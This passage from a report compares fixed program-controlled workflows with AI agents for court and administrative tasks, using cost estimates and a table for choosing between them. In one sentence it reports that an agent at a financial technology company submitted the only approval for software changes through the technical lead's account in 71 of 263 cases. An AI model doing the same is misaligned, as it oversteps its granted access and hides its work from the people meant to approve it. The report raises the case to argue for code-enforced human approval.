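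Kang and colleagues found that putting the graph in the prompt barely helped and made retail results worse, which seems to contradict Dennis and colleagues. But the studies used different measures. Dennis and colleagues had a model grade conversation quality, while Kang and colleagues checked whether the customer's account ended up in the right state all four times. The controls outside the model also differed. Kang's verifier rereads the whole conversation and can move past several steps at once, which suits a customer who answers three questions in one message. The quality of the code around a model may therefore matter more than the amount of it.

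### Loops with a limit

A smaller change is to let the model try again while code counts the attempts. If the late appeal program finds no stamp, the model could write up to three new search queries before the case goes to a clerk.

Retrying only when something is missing makes more sense than always doing extra work. *Utility-Guided Agent Orchestration for Efficient LLM Tool Use* (2026) found that adding a second search to every question nearly doubled the time and raised the score only from 0.163 to 0.170. In *Behavioral Controllability of Agentic Models for Information Extraction* (2026), a fixed workflow found 158 datasets in a set of research papers, while agents that retried poor results found 165 to 168. The study had no complete answer key, so some of the extra datasets may be wrong.

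*A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* describes a software development study by Dhruv and colleagues in which one agent wrote code and another reviewed it, within limits that a program enforced. The pair completed about as many files as a larger team of agents, at about a third of the cost per file.

Code also has to protect the step where a person approves the work. The same source cites a financial technology company that required someone other than the author to approve each change to its software. In 71 of 263 cases, an agent had submitted the only approval through the technical lead's account.

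### A node that can only ask for a person

The simplest way to catch the letter on page 38 is to add one more node. After the seven checks, a model would receive the whole file and the question "Does anything here, outside the seven requirements, need a person's attention?" It would return either a quotation with its page number or nothing, and it would not be allowed to change a finding or recommend a result.

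*MedSWFlow* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a related design for hospital social workers. A program takes each case through six fixed stages, from assessment to evaluation, and the model cannot change their order. When information is missing or unclear, the program likewise leaves the question to a person, marking the gap for the social worker instead of having the model guess. This handles gaps in the information the program expects, but not surprises.

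Such a node would raise false flags. Suppose that 150 of the court's 30,000 yearly requests contain something important outside the seven requirements. If the node catches 100 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other files, it will raise about 1,590 flags, of which one in 16 is useful. At a minute per flag, reviewing them takes about 27 hours a year, which is little time for finding 100 serious problems. But reviewers may stop reading the flags if most are false. If the node wrongly flagged only 1% of the other files, one flag in four would be useful.

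*Priced, not passed* (2026) compares coded rules with AI agents on Brazilian tax audits. It prices a missed defect at the expected fine and a false alarm at the cost of an accountant's time. An improved set of coded rules cost less than every agent. The cheapest arrangement used a model to transcribe the pages and coded rules to check them. Adding an agent to the rules usually increased the cost because of the agent's false alarms.

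In one part of the test, the defects used wording that the rules' keyword lists did not cover. The agent still found 20 of these 45 defects, but it was not clearly cheaper than the rules on them.

The flags would also give a court evidence for changing its list of requirements. If 40 flags in a year involve identity theft, the judges can decide whether to add an eighth requirement.

### How to choose

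The choice depends first on how well the steps are known. To find out, a court can have experienced staff list every step they took on each of 100 closed files. If the same list covers nearly all the files, a fixed flow will fit. If the next step usually depended on the result of the previous one, as in the blacklisting question, an agent or a loop will fit better.

Frequent changes can favor either an agent or a fixed flow, depending on what changes. If documents or websites keep changing their layout, an agent may adapt without new code. This flexibility costs money. In *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, the agent cost about 19 cents per report on a stable healthcare portal, compared with three cents for the scripted robot. If the legal rules change, coded rules take more work to update, but the agency can switch everyone to the new rule on the same day.

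False alarms and missed problems do different amounts of harm. Wrongly flagging a sound appeal takes up a few minutes of a clerk's time, while overlooking identity theft can leave someone with a judgment for a stranger's debt. An agency should estimate both harms before it compares designs, because an agent that finds more problems may also raise more false alarms.

The choice also depends on who uses the result and whether they can check it. *Harnessing LLMs for Reliable Academic Supervision* (2026) suggests that structure around a model helps more than a bigger model when other code uses the output, when someone must defend the decision later, or when a poor result at one step would spoil the next. All three conditions apply to most administrative decisions, but they apply less to a research memo that an attorney will read and rework.

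| | Late appeals | Debt buyers' default judgments | Research on an open legal question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the steps known? | Yes | Mostly, but files can contain surprises | No |
| Do the rules change often? | Rarely | The court is still refining its criteria | The answer may depend on a recent change |
| What can an error cost? | The right to appeal | A judgment against someone who owes nothing | Bad advice, if nobody catches it |
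| Can someone check the result? | In seconds, from the stamp | In minutes, from the quoted pages | Slowly, because a source may be missing |
| Reasonable design | Fixed flow | Fixed flow with a node for surprises | Agent, with an attorney who reads the sources |

The right choice can change when a better model comes out. The Anthropic engineer first tried to cut the harness back all at once, got worse results and couldn't tell which part had mattered. Removing one part at a time worked better. A court could do the same with the Default Assistant, starting by giving the model the whole file instead of using the page search. It could test both versions on the labeled cases and on a few files with an added letter like the one on page 38.
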